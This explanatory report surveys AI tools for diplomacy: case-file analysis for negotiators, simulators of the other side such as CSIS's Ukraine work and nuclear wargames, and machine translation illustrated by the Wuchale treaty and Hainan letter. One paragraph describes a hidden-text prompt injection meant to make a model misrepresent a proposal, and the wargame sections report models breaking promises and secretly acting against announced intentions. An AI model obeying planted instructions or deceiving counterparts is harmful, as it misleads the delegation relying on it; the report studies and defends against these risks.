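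Language models have improved enormously since then, and people have begun trying them in preparation for real negotiations. Foreign ministries now use AI for routine work such as speech-writing, according to WBHM's *Is AI the future of America’s foreign policy?*. GESDA's *Science-based Diplomacy* mentions early efforts to mine the texts of historical negotiations. The closest thing to a field trial took place in July 2025, when climate negotiators from nine African countries worked together with AI support at the UN climate campus in Bonn, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). Climate talks can involve more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of documents, and small delegations have the least time to read them.

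The fullest evidence comes from humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups and local authorities for access to people who need aid. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, interviewed 14 of these negotiators, then watched 18 others prepare one case with ChatGPT and another with a purpose-built tool. The tool sorted a case file into shared ground, each side's interests, and limits neither would cross.

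The negotiators liked having long files summarised and options laid out, and one said that the tool had eliminated hours of meetings. But they would not give up the choice of strategy. When ChatGPT told one of them what to prioritise and what to avoid, the negotiator objected, "That's not up to the AI to decide." They also would not share responsibility with software, since nobody can blame a tool when talks go wrong. They considered building trust to be human work, and one recalled drinking tea with a counterpart for weeks before business could start.

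The negotiators also worried about confidential files, but they were less strict about them. One kept security protocols and confidential documents out of ChatGPT but had become comfortable pasting in transcripts. Ma and colleagues worry that familiarity is making people careless, and a leak can endanger a team in the field.

### The 2026 experiment

A follow-up by Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, tested whether such tools improve preparation. It reports a randomised experiment with 800 people recruited through Prolific, an online panel. The participants were not professional negotiators, and nearly half had no negotiating experience.

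Each participant represented a fictional aid organisation that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp controlled by a militia commander. They had 15 minutes to study 15 documents containing almost 7,000 words of meeting minutes, messages and rumours. To finish in time, they would have had to read about twice as fast as most people do. The researchers then took the documents away and asked questions about both sides' aims and limits, common ground, a realistic deal and its risks. Two experienced negotiators had listed what a good answer would contain, and a language model scored how much of it each participant covered. The researchers had checked the model's scoring against the negotiators' own marking.

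| Support during preparation | Participants | Average coverage (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and a notepad only | 181 | 26.5 |
| Plus a chatbot that had the documents | 260 | 28.8 |
| Plus a completed AI analysis to read | 206 | 29.8 |
| Plus an empty analysis that filled up as they asked questions | 153 | 33.0 |

AI support of any kind added 3.65 points on average (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 6.05). The two structured versions beat the plain chatbot by a further 2.36 points, a difference that was barely statistically significant, and they did not differ reliably from each other. These are small gains from a low base, and even the best group covered only a third of what the negotiators had listed.

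The improvement also matched the headings in the tool. People with a structured analysis recorded more of the commander's limits and of the main conflicts. AI made no detectable difference on the risks of the proposed deal, which had no heading. This matters for designing position tables, because staff may stop looking for anything that has no column.

The analysis included fewer than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study, and completion rates ranged from 45% to 55% across groups. The groups were similar on the traits the researchers recorded, but dropout could still have skewed such a small difference.

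### How the tools fail

Language models sometimes invent facts, and an invented citation is worse than none because it looks like evidence someone has checked. The usual safeguard is to let the model cite only passages that the search has returned, and to link each claim to its source, as the 2026 tool did. The link shows that the passage exists, but someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

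The professionals in the 2024 study were relaxed about such errors because they check everything with colleagues anyway. In the experiment, however, only 72 of the 2,992 messages that participants sent to the AI (2.4%) asked it to check, correct or support a claim. Professionals may well be more careful than an online panel, but neither study measured how many errors its participants missed.

Recorded positions also become outdated. Ten states that backed the cybercrime resolution in committee on 18 November 2019 abstained or did not vote in the plenary vote on 27 December. A table that was accurate in November would have misled a delegation by the end of December, so every entry needs a date, and old entries need a warning. The danger is greater with a chatbot that answers from its training alone, because it may describe the policy of a government that has since lost office.

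A hostile party can also plant documents. It might publish a fake leak, or an ordinary-looking paper with hidden text instructing the language model to describe the party's proposal as a concession. At the February session Sam Dawes, an adviser to Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, asked how to guard against this, and Ramos recommended continually testing sources against known facts. That should catch a false statistic but would do less against a hidden instruction. Hidden instructions call for software that treats everything in a document as material to analyse and never as a command.

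The hardest failure occurs when a tool accurately reports a position that a government has misrepresented. In January 1931 a German official wrote of a proposed customs union with Austria that the plan was "to wrap the project in a pan-European cloak". In early March Berlin told its ambassador in Paris that, if the French asked, he could say he assumed the talks with Austria were about the economic crisis. A French search tool would have recorded that answer as Germany's position, with an accurate citation. A Vienna newspaper revealed the plan on 17 March. Posniak lists deliberate misrepresentation among the problems that current methods handle poorly. A tool can at least separate what a government says from what it does, and give more weight to acts that are hard to reverse, such as sponsoring a resolution.

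### How ready they are

AI tools can now search large collections, compare drafts and summarise long files well enough for a delegation to use them, provided that staff open the sources. Position tables are usable as first drafts, mostly for governments that have already stated their positions. Checking every cell of the hypothetical UNESCO table would take 193 hours at two minutes each, so a delegation would do better to check only the cells its strategy depends on.

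The more ambitious versions are still prototypes. The Belfer Center (2026) invited people to a demonstration of its team's product work on 29 April. Predicting how undecided governments will move is less reliable, and it comes close to simulating the other side. Humanitarian negotiators raised a more basic obstacle. Many of them work where the internet is slow, so they cannot depend on an online model. For confidential cables, a ministry would need a system it controls.

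Stanzel and Voelsen proposed a fair test in 2022: a tool should forecast better than diplomats, or equally well with less effort. Their pilot did not establish whether a tool could do this, and the 2026 experiment compared members of the public with one another. A ministry buying such a tool today would have to run the 2022 test with its own staff.

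## Tools that simulate the other side

Even a delegation that knows everything another government has said has to guess how that government would answer a new proposal. Diplomats usually ask a colleague who knows the country, or have someone play the other side in a rehearsal. A simulator is software that takes a proposal from the user and tries to predict the other side's reaction, such as yes, no or a counteroffer. It needs a description of what the other side wants and a rule for turning that description into a response. Developers can get these from experts' scores, a language model's training, or a program that has played a game against itself.

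### Scores, role-play and self-play

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has built expected-utility forecasting models since the 1980s. Expected utility is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. The models rely on experts to list the factions that will shape a decision and score what each one wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares.

Suppose a government is deciding how many of its 100 military sites to open to inspectors. The army wants 10, the leader 40, the foreign ministry 60 and the finance ministry 80. The program weights each faction by multiplying its influence by its interest in the issue, which gives, say, 72, 60, 40 and 18. The starting forecast is the weighted median, the position with no more than half the total weight on either side, which is the leader's 40. If another crisis distracted the leader and cut that weight from 60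 to 10, the army would outweigh everyone else combined, and the forecast would drop to 10. The program then simulates lobbying. Each faction compares what it could gain by pressing another to shift with what it could lose, some give way, and the program recalculates until the positions settle. The inputs are opinions, though anyone can inspect and dispute them.

Simulating the other side with a language model requires no scoring. A developer tells the model to act as the Russian president, perhaps adds documents on his past positions, and asks how he would respond to a proposal. The answer resembles what people have written about him and what his government has published. Users can ask about any proposal they can put into words, and the reply includes reasons, which make it easy to believe.

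A self-play agent learns by playing a game many times against copies of itself and favouring the moves that won. Self-play requires fixed rules and a final score, so researchers have applied it to board games but not to real negotiations.

### Strategic Headwinds

The best-documented attempt to simulate a live negotiation is Strategic Headwinds, a project on ending the war in Ukraine run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS describes three pieces of work: settlements drafted by a language model, a simulator built on experts' scores, and a survey in which a language model plays national leaders. Journalists tend to describe them as a single system.

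For CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, published in February 2025, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen gave a language model the texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. They asked it in turn what past agreements had in common, what divided Russia and Ukraine, and what could block a deal, and then asked for draft settlements. *The Economist* later put the number of agreements at 374, according to a summary by IADS, a department-store association, titled *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025). CSIS has since described its model as "trained" on past negotiations, but in February the researchers used retrieval, the method behind search tools.

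All the drafts had Russian troops leaving Ukraine. The most ambitious also had the two countries sign a mutual defence pact. When the researchers asked for a version friendlier to Ukraine, the model kept Ukraine non-aligned but left it free to join NATO. Reynolds and Jensen point out that it is unclear how these two terms fit together.

The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* is closer to Bueno de Mesquita's approach. It offers 20 possible clauses on territory, security, economics and justice. According to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, policy specialists and people close to the talks scored the clauses for Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. One score, from 0 to 10, measures how well a clause satisfies a party, and another measures how willing the party is to compromise on it. A statistical model adjusts for differences in how the experts score.

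Users express their priorities by choosing clauses. The simulator marks each party's support, opposition or willingness to negotiate. It also charts each party's overall satisfaction against a red line, which is CSIS's estimate of the party's reservation point, the level below which it would walk out. A button highlights clauses that might improve the draft.

Twenty clauses can be combined into more than a million packages, though some would contradict themselves, so the software can help a user explore the options. But CSIS describes scores only for single clauses. These would not show that Russia might accept peacekeepers only in exchange for sanctions relief, and negotiators create value through such trades. A satisfactory score today also doesn't mean that a party will keep the deal. Jensen and his colleague Yasir Atalan themselves attribute most failed peace deals to commitment problems.

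For the leaders' survey, Atalan and Jensen had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer questions as national leaders, working mostly from news articles. They asked each question 1,000 times and averaged the answers, according to CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* (October 2025). The model and the human experts agreed that NATO membership was off the table for now and that Ukraine could not accept legal recognition of Russia's occupation. But the model's answers for Moscow were much less flexible about Ukrainian rearmament than the experts expected. Its answers also treated Western commercial access to Ukraine's resources as close to a red line. A month later, CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* reported that the AI survey was "very positive" about Western investment in those resources. The two results may reflect different parties' views, but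 CSIS does not reconcile them.

CSIS does not report comparing the scores with any government's actual replies, so the course of the talks is the only test available. President Trump's plan of November 2025 recognised Crimea and the Donbas as Russian, froze the lines in Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, limited the size of Ukraine's army and granted a full amnesty. This is nearly the opposite of the February drafts. The simulator did better at matching the subjects of the plan, since it has clauses on recognition and military limits and none on Russian withdrawal from Ukraine. But the team took its clauses from published proposals, so the match reflects the range of proposals it covered more than an ability to predict.

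Both the experts and the model rated recognition and military limits as unacceptable to Ukraine. This was easy to forecast because Kyiv had been saying so publicly. Russia was harder to predict. Jensen and Atalan saw a high probability that Russia would agree to the plan's initial terms, because the plan gave it a strategic victory. A month later, Russia was keeping to its long-held demands, according to *Trump’s Peace Framework as a Path to a Late 2026 Settlement?* (2025), a note by the consultancy Continuum Economics. This does not cleanly refute the forecast, because it was partly the two analysts' own judgement and because terms can change quickly in such talks. In May 2026, JPMorgan Chase's *Ukraine Endgame* (2026) still discussed the "path" to a settlement.

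### Diplomacy, the board game

A game lets researchers check predictions immediately. In Diplomacy, seven players play European powers, negotiate in private, and then move simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, against people who did not know they were facing a machine. Meta's researchers reported that it scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. Cicero combined a small language model with a planner that predicted the other players' moves. Self-play alone would have taught it to deal with copies of itself, which do not bargain like people, so the researchers also trained it on human games and kept its plans close to what people would do. Later work cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) found that Cicero won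 mainly through better strategy and less through its messages.

Duffy and colleagues built a test harness that lets language models play the board game Diplomacy without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Scores combined survival, territory and speed of winning, and ranged from 29 for the weakest model to 41 for OpenAI's o3. The top models' margins of error overlapped.

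The researchers also used AI judges to track the promises that four of the models made. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. These figures probably overstate deceit, because the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Models in the benchmark issued invalid orders 6–14% of the time, so some broken promises may have been mistakes.

When the researchers rewrote one small model's instructions to urge attack, it won nine out of ten games instead of three. Much of a simulated country's temperament can therefore come from whoever writes its prompt.

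### How models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly tested language models by having them play governments in military crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early wargame in which five models ran groups of eight invented countries. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate version with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

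GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them, and it lost all of those games that it played against another company's model. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Rival models' forecasts also failed in games with a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A simulator that learned a government's habits in calmer times could make the same mistake.

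The most important result for bargaining is that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions among its 30 options, even the smallest, which was symbolic. Real leaders do make concessions, as in 1962, when Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba and Kennedy privately agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. A diplomat who rehearsed against a simulated leader that never conceded might wrongly conclude that no offer was worth making. The game's design may partly explain this result, since every match ended with a winner, which gave the models little reason to look for a deal.

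In August 2026, researchers at CSIS and Scale AI published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, asked every version of each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. An earlier CSIS study, which NPR described in *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), also compared eight models.

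| Test | What counted as forceful | Least forceful | Most forceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS study described by NPR | Recommending force, share of scenarios | GPT-4o and Claude, under 17% | Up to 45%, among Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini |
| Payne | Using tactical nuclear weapons, share of games | GPT-5.2, 64% | Claude Sonnet 4, 86% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use, share of answers | ERNIE, 8% | GLM, 23% |

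The tests measure different things, so the rows do not form a trend. Within each test, though, the choice of model greatly affects how warlike a simulated government looks.

Newer models still differ from one another. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different answers, though nearly every answer was no when the question was whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) placed eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when primed for coercion, but their levels of escalation differed widely, with Kimi K2.6 the most escalatory overall and Claude Opus 4.7 the least. A model's brand doesn't reliably predict its behavior either, since an older Claude threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games in Payne's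 tournament.

The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five runs matched for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real doctrines differ. In a follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This shows that the models can reproduce China's declared policy, but it doesn't show whether a Chinese leader would follow that policy in a crisis.

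Multiple-choice questions also hide the conditions for cooperation, which negotiators most want to see. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

### Why a plausible answer is hard to check

None of these crisis tests compares a model with the government it plays. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people, though the people were American university students, not governments. It gave six models the briefings and options the students had used when role-playing crises over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East, and a wildfire at home. Models picked the same action as the student team 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so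 random choices would have matched roughly 17–33% of the time, and by the second round the models were doing about as well as chance.

Real negotiations provide very few tests of a simulation's accuracy. Suppose a ministry tries twelve packages on a simulated Moscow, which rejects eleven, and the ministry proposes the twelfth. Moscow's reply tests only the forecast for that package. Nobody learns whether Moscow would have rejected the other eleven, one of which might have produced a deal.

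A language model simulating a government can give a clear but misleading reply, because governments bluff and the model learns about them largely from what they and outside observers have published. It can reproduce the reservation point that Moscow claims to have, but not reliably the real one. Stefan Heumann, who sits on the German parliament's expert commission on AI, told NPR that AI would not solve "our intelligence problems on closed societies like North Korea or Russia". The tools are likely to be best informed about open governments, which negotiators least need to simulate.

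Repetition does not help with this. Asking GPT-4o-mini the same question 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of what it tends to answer, but if the model is wrong about the Kremlin, the average will be wrong too.

Researchers could test a simulator on past talks, but the model's training data may include how those talks ended. A fair test needs events that happened after the model was trained, and a single negotiation may offer only ten or so clear replies. Someone flipping a coin would get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time, so that score would be weak evidence that the tool works. With 50 replies and the same success rate, the probability falls to about 0.3%, but the model would probably be out of date by the time a ministry had collected that many.

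Public research on tools that simulate the other side has barely begun. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) of the Belfer Center screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 papers and found 12 that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Seven of the 12 used stand-ins for real foreign policy, such as the board game Diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania note that governments may run secret tests. They also explain that a good score in Diplomacy proves little because the game's rules and possible moves are fixed, whereas real negotiators can dissolve the institutions that set the rules.

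### What simulators can do anyway

Some uses of these tools do not require accurate predictions of the other side. If a simulated Russian negotiator objects that a ceasefire line leaves a reservoir on the wrong side, a specialist can check the objection against a map, even if Moscow would never raise it. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* has the similarly modest aim of widening the range of options without replacing human judgement. Pozniak and Sania propose that testers score such a list of options on whether it covers the main trade-offs, is legally feasible and includes non-escalatory alternatives. Testers can judge all three without knowing what the other government thinks.

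Negotiators can also use these tools to rehearse, preferably against several versions of the counterpart. The Atlantic Council's *Adversary at the Table* (2026) argues that American negotiators would gain from understanding the "range" of Moscow's behaviour at the table. A team could practise against a Moscow that is stalling for time, one that badly needs sanctions relief and one that is divided internally, and look for a proposal that holds up against all three. Using several AI models would also help, given how much they differ.

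Disagreement between a simulator and a ministry's own experts can also show staff what to investigate. When GPT-4o-mini rated Western access to Ukraine's resources as nearly unacceptable while Washington was building a deal around it, the sensible response was to ask experts on Russian policy rather than drop the clause. An expected-utility model can do the same by showing which single assumption, such as the leader's interest in the example above, would reverse the forecast if changed.

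Negotiators should not use an acceptability score to decide how hard to threaten or when to make a final offer, because a mistake could cause the breakdown the tool is meant to prevent. A ministry that wants to rely on such scores could start by recording each forecast, with its date, next to one from its own country desk before the real reply arrives. JPMorgan Chase's report did part of this by opening with the bank's forecast from a year earlier, that Ukraine would most likely be forced into a "Georgia-like" settlement, so readers could compare it with events.

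## Machine translation and cultural interpretation in diplomacy

A delegation has to understand the other side's reply before comparing it with a forecast. Few of its members may speak the other side's language, so they depend on interpreters for speech and translators for documents. Software can now do both jobs to some extent. It works best when a sentence has one correct meaning and everyone wants it understood, but diplomats sometimes choose words because they can mean different things in the two languages.

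### From speech to speech

A conventional system for translating live speech works in four steps. *Recognition* turns the sound into written words. *Segmentation* cuts the stream of words into pieces to translate, often at pauses, because speech has no punctuation. *Translation* converts each piece into the other language, and *synthesis* reads the result aloud in an artificial voice. A mistake at one step passes into the next. If a delegate proposes fifteen inspectors and recognition writes "fifty", the listener hears a fluent sentence with the wrong number.

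Newer systems merge some of these steps. In 2025, the yearly competition run by the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) gave entrants recordings of academic talks that had not been divided into sentences. *CMU's IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation System* (2025) explains that entrants combined a speech encoder, which turns sound into numbers, with a large language model that writes the translation. A merged system avoids some errors between steps, but if it produces no transcript, staff cannot use one to trace a mistake in the translation.

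Live translation also has to start before the sentence ends, which is harder in some languages than in others. In German, "We will not reject this proposal in its present form" becomes "Wir werden diesen Vorschlag in seiner jetzigen Form nicht ablehnen", with "not" and "reject" at the end. At 130 words a minute, those ten words take about four and a half seconds. A system that trails the speaker by two seconds is only about four words behind, so it must either stop after "We will" or guess the verb. If it waits longer, it guesses less often, but the conversation slows down.

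In *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026), Sharipov Ortega and Macháček adapted Canary, an existing speech model, for live translation by checking which part of the recording each new word depends on. If the word depends on the last fraction of a second of sound, the system holds it back, since the next sounds might change it. On their test data, this gave better translations at a given delay than reprocessing a moving window of sound.

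### What the tests measured

The clearest recent comparison of systems that speak their translations is *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026). Its quality score comes from xCOMET, a program trained to imitate human ratings of translations, with 100 as the top mark. These are results for English talks:

| Into | System | Average delay | Quality score |
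|---|---|---|---|
| German | Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | 7.9 seconds | 85.4 |
| Chinese | Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | 5.3 seconds | 72.8 |
| Japanese | Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | 9.4 seconds | 45.5 |
| Japanese | SeamlessStreaming | 2.4 seconds | 42.9 |

In Japanese, the slower system has a delay seven seconds longer than the faster one, but scores less than three points higher. A delay of 9.4 seconds amounts to about 20 words of speech, which is too long for a quick exchange. Scores are not strictly comparable across languages, because the scoring program may be harsher in some than in others. Still, a ministry that had tried the system only in German would know little about how well it works in Japanese.

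Systems in the IWSLT competition produce written translations, so the measured delays exclude the time needed to speak them. The 2026 competition had one class for systems with an average delay under two seconds and another for those under four, not counting computing time. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (Iranzo-Sánchez et al., 2026) describes an entry that translated from English into German, Italian and Chinese with a delay of about 1.9 seconds in the faster class and 3.5 in the slower one. In the faster class, it beat the organisers' baseline by 16.7 points in Italian and 13.5 in German, but by only 3.0 in Chinese.

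The same system translated Czech into English with delays of 1.5 and 2.8 seconds. This result is closer to diplomacy than the others because the Czech development recordings come from sittings of the Chamber of Deputies. The researchers' estimates of delay were also least accurate for Czech.

Human simultaneous interpreters also usually trail the speaker by a few seconds, so the better systems now work at roughly human speed in a few well-studied languages. But none of these tests involved bargaining. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) compares eight of the 2026 entries with live translation products from Google, OpenAI and Gradium on five sets of recordings, which include many academic talks but no set of negotiations.

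### One word in four hundred sentences

Quality scores are averages, which can hide the kind of mistake negotiators fear most. Suppose one system translates 399 sentences of a speech almost perfectly, scoring 95 points on each, but turns "we will not withdraw" into "we will withdraw" in the remaining sentence, which scores 20. Its average is 94.8. A second system translates every sentence correctly but a little clumsily, scoring 94 on each. The second system would be the better choice for a ceasefire talk, despite its lower average.

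A better test for diplomacy would count only errors in words that can change a commitment, such as negations, numbers, dates, names, conditions, and "shall", "should" and "may". If a system makes no errors in 300 sentences containing such words, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sentences without an error for each language pair.

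Translating documents is easier than interpreting live speech because the software has the whole text before it starts. It can look ahead for the verb, translate each term the same way throughout, consult a list of approved terms and revise its own draft. Staff can also have a second system translate the result back into the original language and look for differences, though this misses mistakes that both systems make. A person also has time to read the translation before anyone acts on it.

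### The treaty with two Article 17s

On 2 May 1889, Menelik II of Ethiopia and Count Pietro Antonelli, representing Italy, signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. In the Italian version of Article 17, Menelik consented to use the Italian government for all his dealings with other powers, while the Amharic version said he could do so if he wished. Italy told the other European powers that Ethiopia was now its protectorate, and Menelik found out when European rulers answered his letters by directing him to Rome.

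Menelik renounced the treaty, Italy tried to enforce its own version, and war followed in 1895. Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa on 1 March 1896, and in the peace treaty that October Italy gave up the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia's independence. Historians disagree about whether Antonelli knew that the two versions differed. An accurate translation would have shown Menelik what he was about to sign, but Italy wanted an empire in the region anyway and might have found another pretext for war.

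Software could have missed the difference between the Italian and Amharic versions. The Italian verb phrase, *consente di servirsi*, means roughly "consents to make use of". A tool that matches passages by meaning, as search tools do, would probably rate "consents to use Italy" as very close to "may use Italy", since nearly every word matches. A useful tool has to check each version separately for whether the sentence leaves Menelik a choice.

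### "Very sorry"

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained the 24 crew members. Beijing demanded an apology. Washington refused, maintaining that its crew had done nothing wrong.

On 11 April the American ambassador sent a letter that used "very sorry" twice, once for the loss suffered by the pilot's family and the Chinese people, and once because the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. English speakers say "very sorry" at funerals without admitting fault. Chinese state media translated the phrase as *shenbiao qianyi*, a formal expression of deep apology, though not *daoqian*, the plain word for the apology Beijing had demanded. American officials told their own public that the letter expressed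 regret and was not an apology. The crew left China the next day.

Both governments had other reasons to end the standoff, so the wording may only have made an outcome they wanted easier to announce. Even so, a translator who insisted on settling whether "very sorry" was an apology would have revived the one question the letter let them leave unresolved. A translation program has to choose a Chinese phrase, and unless someone tells it the letter's purpose, it will base that choice on what is usual in similar texts.

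### Two names for one dialogue

On 22 September 2026, President Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications (The Straits Times, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*). He and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China described the talks as a bilateral AI dialogue (NDTV Profit, *China-US AI Talks*).

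The Chinese foreign ministry neither accepted nor rejected "superintelligence", the new US name for artificial intelligence. Its short answer appeared in English in several versions. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), China respects the Americans' "choice of the term". In the version from the French news agency AFP, it respects "the US side's wording", and in Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, "the phrase used by the US side". Every version lets China keep using its own name without contradicting Washington.

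Two months later, each government was still using its own name. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a new dialogue with China on SI", the wording in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Russian agency's Chinese report, *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), changed this to a new *round* of dialogue on *artificial intelligence*. Chinese readers would not learn from it that the two governments use different names, or that Bessent had called the dialogue itself new. On the Phoenix news site iFeng, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) instead translated Bessent's term literally and put it in quotation marks, so readers could see that it was his. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still had "China-US AI Dialogue" in its headline. By then the two sides had set the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話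 登場*.

Differences in terminology matter more when a term sets the scope of a promise than when it names a committee. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". The administration uses "SI" to mean AI of any kind, while many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses both senses. An officer could therefore apply Bessent's sentence to an existing program that picks out targets, or only to machines that do not exist yet. VOA also notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding, so the two governments have no agreed text to check in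 either language.

### Which differences to keep

Both governments knew that the wording of the Hainan letter could be read in two ways. The letter also concerned a past event, so neither side would later act on a mistaken idea of its duties. But at least one party to the Treaty of Wuchale did not know that the treaty's two versions differed, and the disputed article governed how Ethiopia would deal with every foreign power from then on.

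A human or machine translator can leave an ambiguity alone when both sides know about it and nobody's actions depend on how it is resolved. When one side is likely to act on a meaning the other does not accept, the translator should point this out before anyone signs. By this test, the name of the US-China dialogue can stay as it is, but the parties need to settle what "SI" means in a military commitment.

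Software often cannot determine which situation applies, because what each side knows is private information. It can flag the difference to the government it works for and let diplomats decide what to do. That protects a government only if it has such a tool. If Antonelli had run the comparison and Menelik had not, Italy would have learned of the gap and could have kept quiet.

### Article 33 and treaties in several languages

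Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers the interpretation of treaties in several languages. If the parties have authenticated several language versions, meaning that they have formally confirmed each as definitive, all have equal authority unless the parties agree that one prevails. Any other translation is only an aid. Readers must presume that the terms mean the same thing in every authentic version. If a comparison reveals a difference that the ordinary rules of interpretation cannot remove, they must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions, in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

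The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 2001. In 1999 it had issued an urgent order intended to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while it considered Germany's complaint against the United States. Arizona executed him anyway, and the United States argued that such orders were not binding. The English text of the Court's Statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", while the French text uses *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The judges ruled that the orders are binding, because the Court exists to settle disputes with binding decisions and could not do so if a party were free to destroy the subject of the case first.

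The Wuchale texts would have been harder to reconcile, because no single meaning fits both "may" and "must", and the parties disputed the treaty's purpose. Naming one language as decisive would have given a clear answer, but it could have bound the weaker party to a text it could not read. It is much easier to find such a difference during drafting than to resolve it afterward.

### Comparing versions clause by clause

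A comparison tool would first match up the versions, article by article and then sentence by sentence, and list anything that appears in only one of them. Next, a language model would fill in a short form for each clause in each language: who acts, what they do, whether it is required, recommended or optional, and any conditions, exceptions and deadlines. The model should do this without seeing the other version, because reading "must" in the Italian may lead it to read "must" into the Amharic. The tool would then compare the forms, which for Article 17 would differ on whether the act is required or optional.

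Lawyers who read both languages would then review each flagged clause. Some flags would be false alarms, because languages divide up meaning differently. Checking every pair of the UN's six official languages in a 200-clause treaty takes 3,000 comparisons, so a 5% false-alarm rate would give the lawyers 150 needless queries. Checking the other five languages against one reference text cuts the comparisons to 1,000, but it treats that language as the original. An AI mediator that drafted in two languages would need the same check on its own text.

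The tool can save each answer in a shared glossary. Each disputed term would have an entry with the agreed wording in each language, a definition, the date, and the clauses where the term appears. The glossary also needs a way to mark differences that the parties have decided to keep. The entry for the US-China talks would list both names, with a note that they refer to the same body and an instruction to the software not to replace one with the other.

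VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* shows the effect of applying one house term throughout a text. In translating the article from Mandarin, VOA followed the administration's vocabulary so closely that it called Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, an "SI platform". A diplomat who read that phrase in its older sense would be badly misinformed. Glossaries also need regional entries, since Taiwan's standard word for the "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" differs from the mainland's.

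### Reading what people leave unsaid

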